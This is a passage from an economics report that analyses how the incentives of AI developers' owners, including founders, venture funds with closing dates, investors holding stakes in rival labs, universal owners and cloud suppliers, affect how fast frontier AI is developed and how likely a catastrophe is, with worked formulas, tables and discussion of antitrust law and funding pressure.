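An owner who expects to die in a catastrophe also loses more than their shares. If they value their life at the same amount as their stake, they lose twice the stake, so L in the extended formula is 2 and the hurdle falls to about 4.1% a month. A saver with $10,000 in AI shares might value their life at a hundred times that sum or more, which makes L about 100 or more and the hurdle about 0.08% or less. On this reasoning, most small shareholders who believe in the danger should want a much slower pace than the developers would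 choose even under a common rule, but they have too few votes to bring it about. Many small shareholders don't believe in the danger, and one who is seriously ill and hopes that AI will find a cure may have a non-financial reason to want a faster pace.

### A founder and a small investor

Most accidents would leave the owners alive, so their willingness to risk one depends on what else they own. Suppose a founder and an investor each have 100 in the developer from the earlier example, and that the founder has 5 elsewhere and the investor 9,900. Suppose also that each doubling of wealth matters equally to a person however rich they are, which is a common way to describe caution about money. The investor would then accept the faster pace if the chance of an accident was below about 9%. The founder, who could lose almost everything, would accept it only below 2.9%. Both limits are far higher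 than 0.2%, the chance above which speed stops being worthwhile for owners and the public together.

There is good evidence that owners behave this way in ordinary businesses. Faccio, Marchica and Mura (2011), in *Large Shareholder Diversification and Corporate Risk-Taking*, traced what else the largest shareholders of European companies owned. These shareholders controlled 64% of the votes on average, so they could usually decide how much risk to take. Companies took more risk when their largest shareholder's wealth was spread more widely. Moving from the first to the third quartile of diversification raised the volatility of profits by about 7.5%.

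Cautious owners may choose cautious companies, so Faccio and colleagues also looked at events that changed an owner's holdings. Heirs typically had less diversified holdings than the owners they succeeded, and their companies then took less risk. After an owner acquired another company, the owner's existing companies took more risk. These results make it more likely that the owner's finances influenced the company's decisions. But the risk measured here is swings in yearly profits, which is very different from the risk of a catastrophe.

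By this logic, founders with all their wealth in one developer should be more careful than outside investors. Anthropic's founders could sell most of their shares and invest the money elsewhere without losing their majority of the general votes. They would then lose less if an accident bankrupted the company, but they would also gain less from developing AI faster.

### Funds with a closing date

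Venture capital funds usually have a life of ten years, and the managers must return the money, with any gains, by then. Barrot (2014), in *Investor Horizon and the Life Cycle of Innovative Firms*, describes this limit as a compromise between managers, who need time for young companies to grow, and the fund's investors, who need to be sure of getting their money back. Venture investors across Europe expect returns of about 30% a year, according to Manigart in *45% of European VC investments fail or do not secure high returns*.

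An owner with a high discount rate loses more from delay. At 3% a year, the rate in Gan's baseline, $100 is worth $96 today if it arrives after an 18-month race and $84 if it arrives after 69 months under a common rule. At 25% a year, it is worth $72 and $28 respectively. An owner who discounts at 25% would lose about 60% of the payoff's value by accepting the slower pace, even if the payoff were certain.

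However, a fund can sell its shares to a more patient investor instead of waiting for the payoff. If the buyer pays a fair price for the later profits, the fund's closing date shouldn't affect what it wants the company to do. Barrot starts from this argument and looks for cases where it fails. The most likely case is a young company whose insiders know much more about it than any buyer, because its shares would sell for too little until its results became visible.

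Barrot examined investments by 3,435 venture funds between 1980 and 2010. Funds more than three years old chose companies that were on average 3.5 years older than those chosen by younger funds, and that had been through more funding rounds. Barrot found no such pattern among corporate funds, which belong to a larger company, or evergreen funds, which reinvest their proceeds. Both kinds usually have no closing date. The pattern was weaker when stock markets were booming, probably because a fund could then sell even a young company easily.

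This shows that a closing date affects which companies a fund buys, but it doesn't show that a fund makes a company it already owns move faster. Barrot's other main result is that companies backed by funds with more time left increased their stock of patents more, which is some evidence against a simple link between impatience and innovation. However, those funds may have picked more inventive companies, or invested in them at an age when patents grow quickly anyway.

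Venture money could also have gone into AI because AI was moving quickly. Barrot quotes the economist Josh Lerner's observation that the ten-year limit steers funds towards fields such as software, where innovation is fast. In a 2011 survey by the funds' trade association, almost 40% of venture firms had moved money away from companies working on treatments for major diseases because approval takes so long. If investors choose industries this way, impatient owners will be common in a fast-moving industry even if they did nothing to speed it up.

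Fund managers typically earn a share of any gains but do not repay losses, which gives them a reason to gamble when they have little to lose. Barrot (2017), the published version of the study, adds that funds with high early returns chose less innovative companies, presumably to protect what they had made. Early investors in OpenAI and Anthropic now have large gains to protect too, so this is weak evidence that they might prefer a safe sale to a risky race.

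Investors who plan to sell can put pressure on a company through its chief executive's pay. *Investor Horizon and CEO Horizon Incentives* (2009) looks at venture capitalists around the time of an IPO and reports that influential shareholders who are about to sell give managers incentives to raise the company's current value. An AI company could raise its share price before a sale by training a stronger model, but also by releasing an existing one early, signing customers or cutting research costs.

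### Putting impatience into the hurdle

A higher discount rate raises the hurdle. The figures that follow were calculated for this report by putting other discount rates into Gan's formula and keeping the rest of Gan's baseline. Dividing 25% a year by 12, as Gan does with 3%, gives a monthly rate of 2.08%. With three developers, discounting and the hazard externality together add 6.25 percentage points to the hurdle, up from 0.75. The contest still adds 7.5 points, so the total is 13.75%, compared with 8.25% at 3%.

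| Owners' discount rate, per year | Discounting and hazard externality | Hurdle with the contest at 7.5% | Contest needed to explain a hurdle of 8.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.75% | 8.25% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 10% | 5.75% |
| 25% | 6.25% | 13.75% | 2% |
| 33% | 8.25% | 15.75% | 0% |

The timeline would change proportionally less than the hurdle. In Gan's results, a hurdle of 10.6% is already enough to make four developers spend 95% of their computing on research, the most the model allows. Three developers with a hurdle of 13.75% would spend the same share, but their takeoff period would shrink from 18 months to 14.6, and the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75% to 81%.

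Impatience makes a much bigger difference when nobody can win the prize by arriving first. Patient developers in that situation take 55 months. Developers with a 25% discount rate would have a hurdle of 6.25%, between Gan's hurdles for two and for three racing developers, so they would take 18 to 28 months. Impatient owners would also choose a looser common rule, with a hurdle of 2.08% a month, and the chance of catastrophe would be between 12% and 33% instead of 6%.

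A rate of 25% is probably too high here. Venture funds aim for large returns partly because many of their investments disappoint. Manigart reports that 45% either fail or return no more than twice the money invested. That part of the target compensates for risk, but r in the formula accounts only for delay. A fund that can sell its shares at a fair price should also consider the buyer's discount rate for anything that happens after the sale. If the buyer is a pension fund, that rate might be 10% or less.

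The last column of the table shows a more serious problem. Gan fitted the contest to an assumed racing speed, so the contest accounts only for the part of the hurdle that discounting and the hazard externality can't explain. If owners discount at 25%, the contest accounts for only 2 points at the same speed, and its share of the gap between the hurdles under racing and under a common rule falls from 94% to 32%.

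The two versions of the industry move at the same pace for different reasons. At the 25% discount rate, a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by only 1.27, compared with 2.5 in Gan's baseline, so customers hardly reward a lead and the owners race mostly because they are impatient. At 33%, impatience alone would produce this pace. The pace therefore can't show whether developers are chasing a prize or serving impatient owners. Comparing developers that face the same rivals would be more informative. If impatience matters, those with patient owners should move more slowly than those with impatient owners.

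The explanation also affects which policies would work. In Gan's model, publishing all findings immediately would lower the hurdle to the discount rate, which is 0.25% a month for patient owners but 2.08% for impatient ones.

### Owners who can afford to wait

Much of the money invested in the leading developers does not have to be returned by a set date. Amazon and Alphabet hold their Anthropic shares as companies rather than through funds that must close, and Microsoft holds its OpenAI stake the same way. The corporate funds in Barrot's study did not change their choices as they aged. The OpenAI Foundation and the sovereign funds of Singapore and Abu Dhabi also have no obvious need to sell within ten years. Corporate investors can still care about timing, however. Amazon made most of its promised OpenAI investment depend on a listing or on artificial general intelligence. Venture funds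 do not have the deciding votes at OpenAI and Anthropic, so their discount rate affects decisions only if directors or founders choose to serve their interests.

Owners' patience has a limited effect if the contest is as strong as Gan's baseline assumes. Even owners who didn't discount the future at all would face a hurdle of 7.5% a month, because they would still want to win.

Founders may also care about more than money. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs firms only their profits, and they note that firms would find it easier to keep to a safe pace if they also counted some of the harm to society. A founder with a mission might do so. But Tan describes a founder who wants to deploy first because they believe their own company is safer than its rivals. Suppose the founder would count a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000, and thinks their own system has a 95% chance of being safe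 and a rival's has 90%. By their estimate, deploying before the rival reduces their expected loss from 100 to 50. If deploying costs 20, they would do it even if the system never earned anything. The more they fear a catastrophe, the larger this gain seems to them, even if they are wrong about the rival.

Uncertainty is another reason for owners to prefer a slower pace. Deploying a dangerous system may be impossible to undo, while a company that waits can still deploy later. Economists call the value of keeping that choice open an option value. Suppose that deploying a system now is equally likely to earn the owners 300 or cost them 200, for an average gain of 50. If a year of testing would reveal which outcome to expect, owners who wait can deploy only in the good case. Their average gain is then 150 a year from now, which is worth about 146 today at a discount rate of 3% and 120 at 25%.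 Both values exceed 50, so both patient and impatient owners should wait.

Limited liability can lead impatient owners to deploy at once instead of waiting. If the company is worth only 50 and the owners can lose no more than that, deploying at once is worth 125 to them on average. Owners who discount at 3% would still rather wait, but those who discount at 25% would deploy. Competition can change the patient owners' choice too. If a rival has more than about a 14% chance of taking the prize during the year of testing, waiting is worth less than 125 to them as well.

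Gan's hurdle leaves out this option value, because developers in the model can't slow down after learning that the danger is worse than they thought. Including it would make delay more attractive, especially to owners who are very unsure about the danger and expect testing to settle the question. Tan cites work by the economist Helen Weeds in which uncertainty leads two rivals to hold back together before they race.

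Tan expects the value of waiting to shrink in a winner-take-all race, but to recover if the leader can verify that its rival is far behind, because the leader could then take its time over safety. Information about a rival's progress could be dangerous near the end of the race, though, because a player that learned its rival was about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system.

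## Investors who hold stakes in rival developers

Economists call it common ownership when the same investor holds shares in competing companies. In Gan's baseline, most of the reward for speed comes from taking the prize from a rival. An investor with equal stakes in both companies gains nothing from that, because one stake loses what the other wins. If such investors could set the pace of AI development, they might choose a much slower one.

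The idea that shared investors can weaken competition comes from research on prices. *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2017) describes an industry with two equal companies. If one cuts its price, it wins customers and may earn more, but its rival loses more than the first company gains, because prices fall across the market. An investor with equal stakes in both would rather they kept prices high, as two divisions of a monopoly would.

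Common ownership, in which the same investors hold stakes in rival companies, may weaken competition without a merger or an agreement between the companies. The companies may never speak to each other, but managers who care about their shareholders may compete less hard. Common ownership may also have no effect. A fund with small stakes in every company would profit from weaker competition but could not bring it about if no manager listened to the fund.

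### How many investors hold both

In June 2026 WIRED counted about 90 venture firms and other money managers that had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, using data from PitchBook, which tracks private investment. They made up almost 42% of OpenAI's investors and nearly a third of Anthropic's, according to NDTV. By September the count was at least 95, according to *Silicon Valley's big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026), a New York Times story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Herald Business reported that more than 30 of these investors also own part of SpaceX, including Sequoia Capital, Founders Fund, Coatue and the fund manager T. Rowe Price.

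Venture firms used to regard investing in rival companies as a conflict of interest. When Sound Ventures, which had already backed OpenAI, wanted to invest in Anthropic around 2023, it asked the chief executives of both companies for permission, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. Bloomberg's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) described the practice as "once taboo". The taboo may never have been very strong outside the best-known rivalries. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Common Venture Capital Investors Are Reshaping the Startup Landscape* (2024) reports that the share of startups with a venture investor who also owned part of another startup in the same industry or product market rose from less than 10% in 1995 to more than 50% by 2018.

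A count of investors doesn't show how much they own. PitchBook's list includes some who bought shares from employees or earlier investors, and many of the stakes are small. Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed and Iconiq each hold only 1 to 2% of Anthropic, according to Drecksler's (2026) newsletter item *Anthropic and OpenAI share at least 95 investors*. By comparison, the venture firm Accel owned 11.4% of Facebook when Facebook went public.

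### The hurdle with shared owners

Gan's developers have no shareholders in common, so the extension below is this report's own, using Gan's baseline figures. Let w be the weight a developer gives to a dollar of a rival's value relative to a dollar of its own. At w = 0 the developer ignores its rivals, as in Gan's race, and at w = 1 it values a rival's dollar as much as its own. An investor who owns 2% of one developer and 1% of another would want the first to use w = 0.5, because a dollar lost by the second costs the investor half as much as a dollar lost by the first.

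As before, a developer that arrives a month sooner gains r + k(N − 1)s/N of its own expected value and loses V/N.

Each rival also loses V/N from the hazard and ks/N because its own chance of winning the prize has fallen. The developer gives the losses of its N − 1 rivals a weight of w, which adds w(N − 1)(V + ks)/N to its cost.

The developer stops speeding up when gain and cost are equal. Multiplying both sides by N and solving for V gives:

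**V = [Nr + k(N − 1)s(1 − w)] / [1 + (N − 1)w]**

Shared ownership lowers the hurdle in two ways. It shrinks the contest, because the developer counts part of a rival's loss as its own, and it makes the developer count more of the hazard. With three developers, a weight of 0.25 cuts the contest by a quarter but the whole hurdle by almost half. The chances of catastrophe below come from Gan's results for the same or similar hurdles.

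| Weight on rivals' value | Hurdle per month | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.25% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 6.25% | 53 to 66% |
| 0.25 | 4.25% | a little under 49% |
| 0.5 | 2.25% | 12 to 33% |
| 1 | 0.25% | 6% |

At a weight of 1, the hurdle is the same as under a common rule, so investors with equal stakes in every developer would want the pace that rule sets. Even a weight of 0.07 would lower the hurdle to about 6.8%. At that hurdle, the developers in Gan's model spend 25% of their computing on research instead of 50%, and the takeoff period lasts 22 months instead of 18.

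The table assumes that shared investors own part of every developer in the race. If two of three developers had exactly the same owners and the third shared none of them, the hurdle at the start would be 2.25% for the two and still 8.25% for the third. The two would slow down and the third would pull ahead. An investor with stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic but not in their Chinese competitors is in roughly this position, and might well prefer that both companies keep racing once a third is in front.

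A large investor in two rivals may also favour the one in which it holds the larger stake. Amazon owns 14.7% of Anthropic, while its unconditional $15 billion bought about 1.8% of OpenAI at the March 2026 valuation. When Anthropic speeds up at OpenAI's expense, Amazon loses only about 12 cents through OpenAI for every dollar it gains through Anthropic, so it has almost as much reason to want speed as an owner of Anthropic alone. It would want OpenAI to slow down even if the delay made nothing safer, because Anthropic would then be more likely to win. This calculation leaves out the money Amazon earns by selling computing to developers.

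### Whether shared investors have any influence

The formula describes a real company only if the people who decide its pace care about its rivals' value. But the founders and trust with the decisive votes at Anthropic, and the nonprofit that appoints OpenAI's board, are not shared investors like Sequoia. Spark Capital's Yasmin Razavi was the only outside investor on Anthropic's board in September 2026, according to Drecksler, while Facebook's board had three venture investors when the company went public.

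Azar and colleagues argue that shared owners can weaken competition without asking managers for anything, because managers often prefer a quiet life and may stop competing hard if no large shareholder pushes them to. But this works only where shared investors have replaced concentrated owners. Azar and colleagues note that activist hedge funds with a large stake in one company do push it to compete. The founders of AI developers are also concentrated owners, and they don't need anyone to tell them to compete.

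Investors could also withhold money to press a developer to slow down. This might have worked when Anthropic was small and more than 20 venture firms had turned it down. By September 2026, it had raised more than $130 billion from about 300 investors. Menlo Ventures wanted to invest more than its own funds allowed, so it gathered $750 million from many smaller investors in 2024, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. A fund that offered money on condition that Anthropic slowed down would have been easy to replace.

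Alphabet owns Google DeepMind outright, so it can set the pace there without persuading another company, and it also owns about 13.7% of Anthropic. If the race were between Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and all three were equally valuable, counting the Anthropic stake would lower Alphabet's hurdle from 8.25% to about 6.8%, before any revenue from selling computing to Anthropic. Its rivals would have no matching reason to slow down, so the effect on the whole race would be smaller. It isn't known whether Alphabet's managers think about the stake this way when they decide how fast to develop Gemini.

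### Air fares

The best-known evidence that shared owners weaken competition comes from American airlines, where the same fund managers are often among the largest shareholders of several carriers. Azar and colleagues measured how much the airlines flying each route had owners in common. When this measure rose on a route, fares there tended to rise too. They estimate that fares on the average route were 3 to 7% higher than they would have been if the airlines had separate owners. For comparison, airlines' average net profit margin in 2015 was 4%.

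Passenger numbers fell where common ownership rose, which doesn't fit the explanation that investors bought airline shares because they expected demand to grow, and that this growth pushed up fares. Azar and colleagues also looked at BlackRock's 2009 purchase of another fund manager, Barclays Global Investors. The purchase combined two sets of airline shares for reasons that had little to do with airlines, and it increased common ownership more on some routes than on others. Comparing the routes gave a larger estimate, that common ownership raised fares by 10 to 12%. The purchase alone raised average fares by about half a percent.

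These results are disputed. The measure of common ownership combines who owns the airlines with each airline's share of passengers on the route, and either could explain the link with fares. In *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022) replaced the real owners with invented ones, kept the real market shares, and still found a strong link. When they kept the real owners and invented the market shares, the link disappeared. They also found that in half of the quarters studied, at least one major airline was bankrupt. The link is much weaker if shareholders of a bankrupt airline are assumed to have lost their control or their claim on its profits.

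Azar, Schmalz and Tecu replied that the test with invented data was faulty. According to *A Refutation of 'Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects'*, the version meant to hold market shares fixed moved in the opposite direction to them, because airlines enter and leave routes during the period. After correcting this, they found that changes in ownership do predict changes in fares, and that their original estimates had been too low. This correction doesn't answer the objection about bankruptcy, which doesn't depend on the faulty test. Shared ownership may well have raised fares, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

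Even a firm finding that shared ownership raises airline fares would apply only loosely to AI. Investors with stakes in rival companies can benefit from higher prices, but AI developers could raise their prices while racing just as hard to build stronger models. Higher prices might even speed up the race by paying for more computing.

### Drug startups

Research on drug companies is a closer match, because their investors decide which projects continue. In *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency*, Li, Liu and Taylor (2019) found that when a competitor pulls ahead on a similar drug, a startup is less likely to advance its own project or raise more venture money if the two share a venture investor. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, the study covered 1,045 projects in early human trials at 481 American startups, 39% of which shared an investor with a close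 competitor.

In one case, the venture firm NEA had invested in two Boston startups, Intarcia and Rhythm Pharmaceuticals, that were testing obesity drugs. Rhythm's drug had reached phase 2 trials by December 2012. NEA then stopped funding Intarcia, which gave up its obesity drug and turned to diabetes.

Venture investors can therefore make a company abandon a race, but they slowed only the company that was behind, not the leader. Even this could make AI development safer, because in Gan's model a race between two developers is less dangerous than one between three. It could also make developers hurry more before investors choose. If investors fund several rivals, wait for one to get ahead and then drop the others, each startup has an extra reason to be ahead at that point, which would raise the contest sensitivity k.

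In an earlier abstract, Li, Liu and Taylor limited these effects to markets with few competitors and to investors with larger stakes, among other conditions. Frontier AI development has few competitors, but a venture firm with 1% of Anthropic has much less leverage than one that supplies much of a small drug company's money. When a shared investor abandoned a drug startup, other venture firms often didn't replace the funding, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have had hundreds of other investors to ask.

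Sharing an investor can also bring a startup more money. Leccese found that startups whose investor had already backed another company in the same business area raised more capital, and were more likely to get further funding, than startups that shared no investor with a competitor. The startup that the investor had backed first was usually worse off, unless both investments came in the same year. If AI follows this pattern, investors who backed OpenAI first and Anthropic later may have helped to create a faster rival to OpenAI.

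### When rivals learn from each other

Shared investors can lead rival companies to do more research, even if the companies compete less. Other companies often copy or build on a company's invention, but the inventing company ignores this benefit to them when it decides how much to spend. An investor who also owns stakes in the other companies would want it to spend more. *Innovation* (Antón, Ederer and colleagues, 2024) models this effect alongside the business that an invention takes from rivals. Common ownership raises innovation if companies learn a lot from each other and lowers it if they mainly take each other's customers.

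Researchers studying American listed companies compared the kinds of technology two companies had patented to measure how much they could learn from each other, and compared the companies' descriptions of their products to measure how directly they competed. On average, common ownership had no clear relationship with research spending. An increase in common ownership went with more innovation, as measured by patents, at about half the companies and with less at the other half.

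Antón and colleagues then used BlackRock's purchase of Barclays Global Investors to test whether ownership was the cause. They found limited evidence that the purchase increased patenting among companies with similar technology, and no robust evidence that it reduced innovation among direct competitors. The second result matters more here because the argument for a slower pace depends on common ownership reducing research by rivals.

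Frontier developers are close on both measures, since they sell similar chatbots and coding tools to the same customers and train their models with similar methods. Their shared investors' interests therefore depend on how much one developer's findings help the others. In Gan's baseline, each developer keeps its findings private, so the others don't benefit. If findings leak quickly, shared investors might want all the developers to do more research, because each developer's research would add to the others' value.

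### Owning a slice of everything

The most diversified investors, such as some pension funds and index-fund managers, hold shares across the whole stock market, not just in AI companies. Researchers call them universal owners. They can't avoid damage to the economy by selling one company's shares and buying another's. Azar and colleagues cite one count in which BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together are the largest shareholder in 88% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

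For example, suppose the three AI developers are worth $600 billion together, all other companies are worth $60 trillion, and AI will eventually add another $6 trillion to the value of those other companies. An investor owns 1% of every company. Delaying AI by a month costs the investor 0.25% of their share of the $6.6 trillion that depends on AI, but a catastrophe would destroy their share of the full $66.6 trillion. If this investor could set the pace for all three developers, their hurdle would be about 0.025% a month, a tenth of the hurdle under a common rule.

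A smaller accident could reverse this. If it bankrupted the developers but left other companies intact and still able to use AI, the investor would have only $6 billion at risk. A month's delay would cost the same as before, so the hurdle would rise to 2.75%. Universal owners therefore have a strong reason to want caution only if they expect a disaster to reach the rest of the economy. Those who mainly worry about one developer failing may want AI to arrive sooner than the developers' other owners do.

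Some evidence suggests that broad ownership affects prices differently from ownership within one industry. A follow-up study of airlines, *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, found that fares rose with common ownership among airlines but fell when the airlines' investors owned more companies in other industries. Shared ownership by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street was associated with lower fares, while shared ownership by other investors was associated with higher ones. This makes sense if the largest funds also own companies that buy plane tickets. Most of the companies they own would similarly be customers of AI developers and want cheap, capable AI.

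Many venture investors with stakes in rival developers also seem to want more AI. One venture investor told the New York Times that few large funds want to say they "missed both" OpenAI and Anthropic. When Sequoia joined a $6 billion funding round for xAI while holding shares in OpenAI, The Information compared backing rival AI developers to buying an index fund, which people do when they expect the whole market to grow but don't know which company will do best. An investor with that view would like the developers to waste less money fighting each other, but might not want the technology to slow down.

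### Competition law

A shared investor who persuaded rival developers to slow down together could also run into legal trouble. In the United States, section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids buying shares in a company if the purchase may substantially lessen competition. Section 8 generally forbids the same person from sitting on the boards of two competing corporations. According to Dennis and colleagues, the law professor Einer Elhauge argued in 2015 that regulators should use section 7 against share purchases that leave competitors with shared investors. In January 2022, American regulators asked for comments on how common ownership affects mergers.

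Other proposals go further. Eric Posner, Fiona Scott Morton and Glen Weyl suggested in 2016 that investors should either own less than 1% of an industry or hold shares in only one company within it. Posner later proposed banning common owners from communicating with managers. Dennis and colleagues object that such limits would make it harder for ordinary savers to spread their risk. In AI, forcing large investors to choose between OpenAI and Anthropic would also push the weight w towards zero. A rule meant to protect customers from high prices would therefore remove one of the few reasons an owner might have to want a slower race.

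The developers could try to agree on a slower pace themselves. Gan notes that the US Department of Justice judges qualifying research ventures and standard-setting by a rule of reason, weighing the benefits of cooperation against the harm to competition instead of condemning such cooperation automatically. Developers could argue that slower research would free computing power for customers. But customers would also wait longer for better models, and Gan doesn't claim they would be better off overall.

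The signatories of the White House Accord promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the law firm Crowell & Moring warned that even this may raise antitrust concerns. Companies that privately agreed to limit their research would face a greater legal risk, and an investor who carried promises between them could become part of any antitrust case. A law limiting every developer's pace would largely avoid this risk, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other.

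## Funding that depends on growth

A frontier developer might need to hurry to avoid running out of money, even if its owners were patient, they held shares in all its rivals, and no investor asked for speed.

The pressure to build stronger models reinforces itself. A stronger model needs more computing, which costs more than the developer earns, so the developer sells new shares or borrows. The price of the new shares depends largely on how fast revenue is growing. Revenue grows when customers prefer the developer's models to a rival's, and the developer needs a stronger model to keep those customers.

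OpenAI missed several monthly revenue targets in early 2026 after losing ground to Anthropic among programmers and business customers, according to *OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026), a note from the data company PitchBook. That spring OpenAI gave up some consumer products, including its video generator Sora. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company had to make sure its next model had enough computing power, according to *ChatGPT maker OpenAI shifts its focus to business users amid Anthropic pressure* (Associated Press, 2026). About 95% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users paid nothing, so OpenAI was looking to businesses for growth.

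### Money in instalments

Investors usually fund a young company in instalments, known as staged financing, so that they can stop if the company disappoints. Suppose a company needs $20 billion this year and another $20 billion next year. If its value doubles from $100 billion to $200 billion in between, the existing owners give up about 9% of the company in the second round. If its value stays at $100 billion, they give up about 17%. Founders who control the votes can refuse to speed up, but they still depend on investors choosing to buy the next round of shares.

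High share prices make growth more urgent. On 24 November 2026 Anthropic's market value was about 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. If sales stopped growing, the company would need about 40 years to bring in revenue equal to its market value, before subtracting any expenses. People who buy at that price expect much larger sales, and they will pay less next time if growth slips.

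*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025, about whether companies would release models that could do AI research or keep them for their own use. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected a public release. Financial pressure was the most common argument for release, appearing in 10 of the 25 interviews. One startup founder said that labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and must show investors that revenue is growing. OpenAI raised six times that amount in a single round about six months later.

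The study is small, since only 25 of the 182 invited researchers took part. It also concerns the release of models, which can slow the development of new ones. A developer that sells its strongest model must serve customers with computing power that it could otherwise use to train the next one. In ten interviews, participants cited limited computing power as a reason to keep a model internal. The need for revenue may therefore slow research this year while funding faster research later.

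### What six months of delay can cost

Developers have to order computing long before they know what they will earn. Friar told a podcast that OpenAI must pay today for capacity that will appear one, two or three years later, according to 赵, in *OpenAI CFO：当AI让一切“经验”贬值，什么才是企业的稀缺品？*. Rolfes added up OpenAI's commitments as of April 2026:

| Supplier | Mainly sells | OpenAI's commitment |
|---|---|---|
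| Broadcom | Chips | $350 billion |
| Oracle | Cloud computing | $300 billion |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing | $250 billion |
| Amazon | Cloud computing | $138 billion |
| Nvidia | Chips | $100 billion |
| AMD | Chips | $90 billion |
| CoreWeave | Cloud computing | $22 billion |

These add up to $1.25 trillion. Rolfes's headline total of $1.15 trillion seems to leave out a $100 billion extension of the Amazon contract. The Oracle contract alone requires $60 billion a year from 2027, more than the $53 billion of net revenue that OpenAI expected for that year. In April OpenAI was earning about $2 billion a month, enough over a full year to cover 40% of a year's payments to Oracle.

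Press reports that month described friction inside OpenAI over whether it could pay for its future computing if growth did not pick up. Friar and Sam Altman called the reports "ridiculous". Rolfes treats the denial as a sign that the reports were close to the truth, but the two executives would probably have denied false reports too.

An example shows why fixed bills matter. Suppose a developer has $15 billion in cash and $4 billion in monthly revenue. It has agreed to pay $5 billion a month for computing and spends $1 billion a month on everything else, so it loses $2 billion a month. It expects to release a new model in six months that will raise monthly revenue to $7 billion and make the developer profitable. If the model arrives on time, the developer will have $3 billion left.

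Suppose the developer decides to test the model for another six months. It loses another $12 billion and is $9 billion short before the new revenue starts. If the contract had let it cut its computing bill to $3 billion a month during the extra testing, it would have broken even and kept its $3 billion.

The developer could sell shares to raise the missing $9 billion, but its growth has stalled, and investors may not be able to tell whether the cause is caution or failure. Suppose the company is worth $300 billion but investors now value it at $180 billion. They would want 4.8% of it for their $9 billion, a stake actually worth $14.7 billion. The existing owners would lose the $5.7 billion difference, which is 1.9% of the company's actual value, or about 0.32% for each month of delay.

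Gan's formula for the hurdle has no term for this loss. If c is the share of its value that a developer loses through funding trouble for each month it waits, the formula becomes:

**V = N(r + c) + k(N − 1)s**

Funding trouble has the same effect as a higher discount rate. If all three developers in Gan's baseline were in this position, the hurdle would rise from 8.25% to 9.2% a month. It would rise much more if the developer might fail to raise the money at all. A 10% chance of bankruptcy over the six months would cost the owners about 1.67% of the company's value per month and add 5 percentage points to the hurdle. A developer close to bankruptcy also has less to lose from an accident, so it would be more tempted to skip the testing.

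Some of this pressure may already be included in the 7.5 points that Gan attributes to the contest. A law that slowed every developer equally would remove the contest, but developers would still owe their computing bills. Some could go bankrupt unless suppliers agreed to wait, so a government that wanted a slower pace might have to deal with the computing contracts as well as the research.

Developers differ a lot in how much they need outside money. Rolfes estimates Anthropic's obligations at roughly $100 billion, about one-twelfth of OpenAI's. Anthropic also raised $93.5 billion in its stock-market listing. Alphabet and Meta can pay for AI out of their advertising profits. Some of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected labs inside larger technology companies to be freer to withhold models. If the need for money sets the pace, OpenAI should be in the greatest hurry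 of the leading American developers.

### Suppliers that own shares

Some cloud providers own part of the AI developers that buy their services. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, examined three such arrangements: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) cites public figures showing that Microsoft invested $13.75 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion. In return, the developers agreed to spend a large part of the money on cloud services from their investors. Anthropic committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud services, more than Google had invested.

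FTC staff use the term "circular spending" for deals in which a cloud company invests in an AI developer that spends some of the money on that company's cloud. They suggest that cloud companies may use these deals to limit their possible losses. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion, the developer spends $8 billion of it on the company's cloud, and the company makes a profit of 40 cents on each dollar. It earns $3.2 billion, so it breaks even if its shares in the developer turn out to be worth only $6.8 billion.

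One cloud company said publicly that separate teams had decided on the investment and negotiated the cloud contract. But internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw investments and cloud contracts as linked. One company listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for a partnership. Another noted that it could resell the capacity or use it itself if its partner could not pay.

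The three partnerships had brought in more than $20 billion of investment by January 2025, according to an FTC summary. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's commitment to Microsoft alone was more than ten times that amount.

A supplier that owns part of a developer can still make money if that developer loses the race. Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry and has invested in OpenAI, xAI and the cloud company CoreWeave, according to Jing, a former FTC employee who worked on the study and holds shares in Nvidia and Microsoft. If a rival overtakes OpenAI, Nvidia's OpenAI shares may fall, but it can sell chips to the rival. So who wins matters less to Nvidia, or to an investor with stakes in every developer, than to an owner of OpenAI alone. But unlike that investor, Nvidia would lose sales if a slower race meant developers bought fewer chips.

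The effect of a slowdown on computing suppliers depends on what developers slow down. A developer that pauses training can use the same chips to serve customers, and Friar has described computing as the scarcest resource in AI, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI shifts focus from AI demos to everyday use in 2026 strategy*. Suppliers need spending on computing to grow, which can happen without a rapid rise in capability, so they have more reason to resist a cap on data centres than a rule about safety testing. When AI executives called for slower development in September 2026, Nvidia and Microsoft responded in ways that did not conflict with selling more computing. Nvidia's Jensen Huang replied that speed and safety were compatible. Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported placing outside testers inside the labs, as long as a handful of organisations did not control them, according to ynet's *אחרי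 סוף השבוע המטורף*, an Israeli news report.

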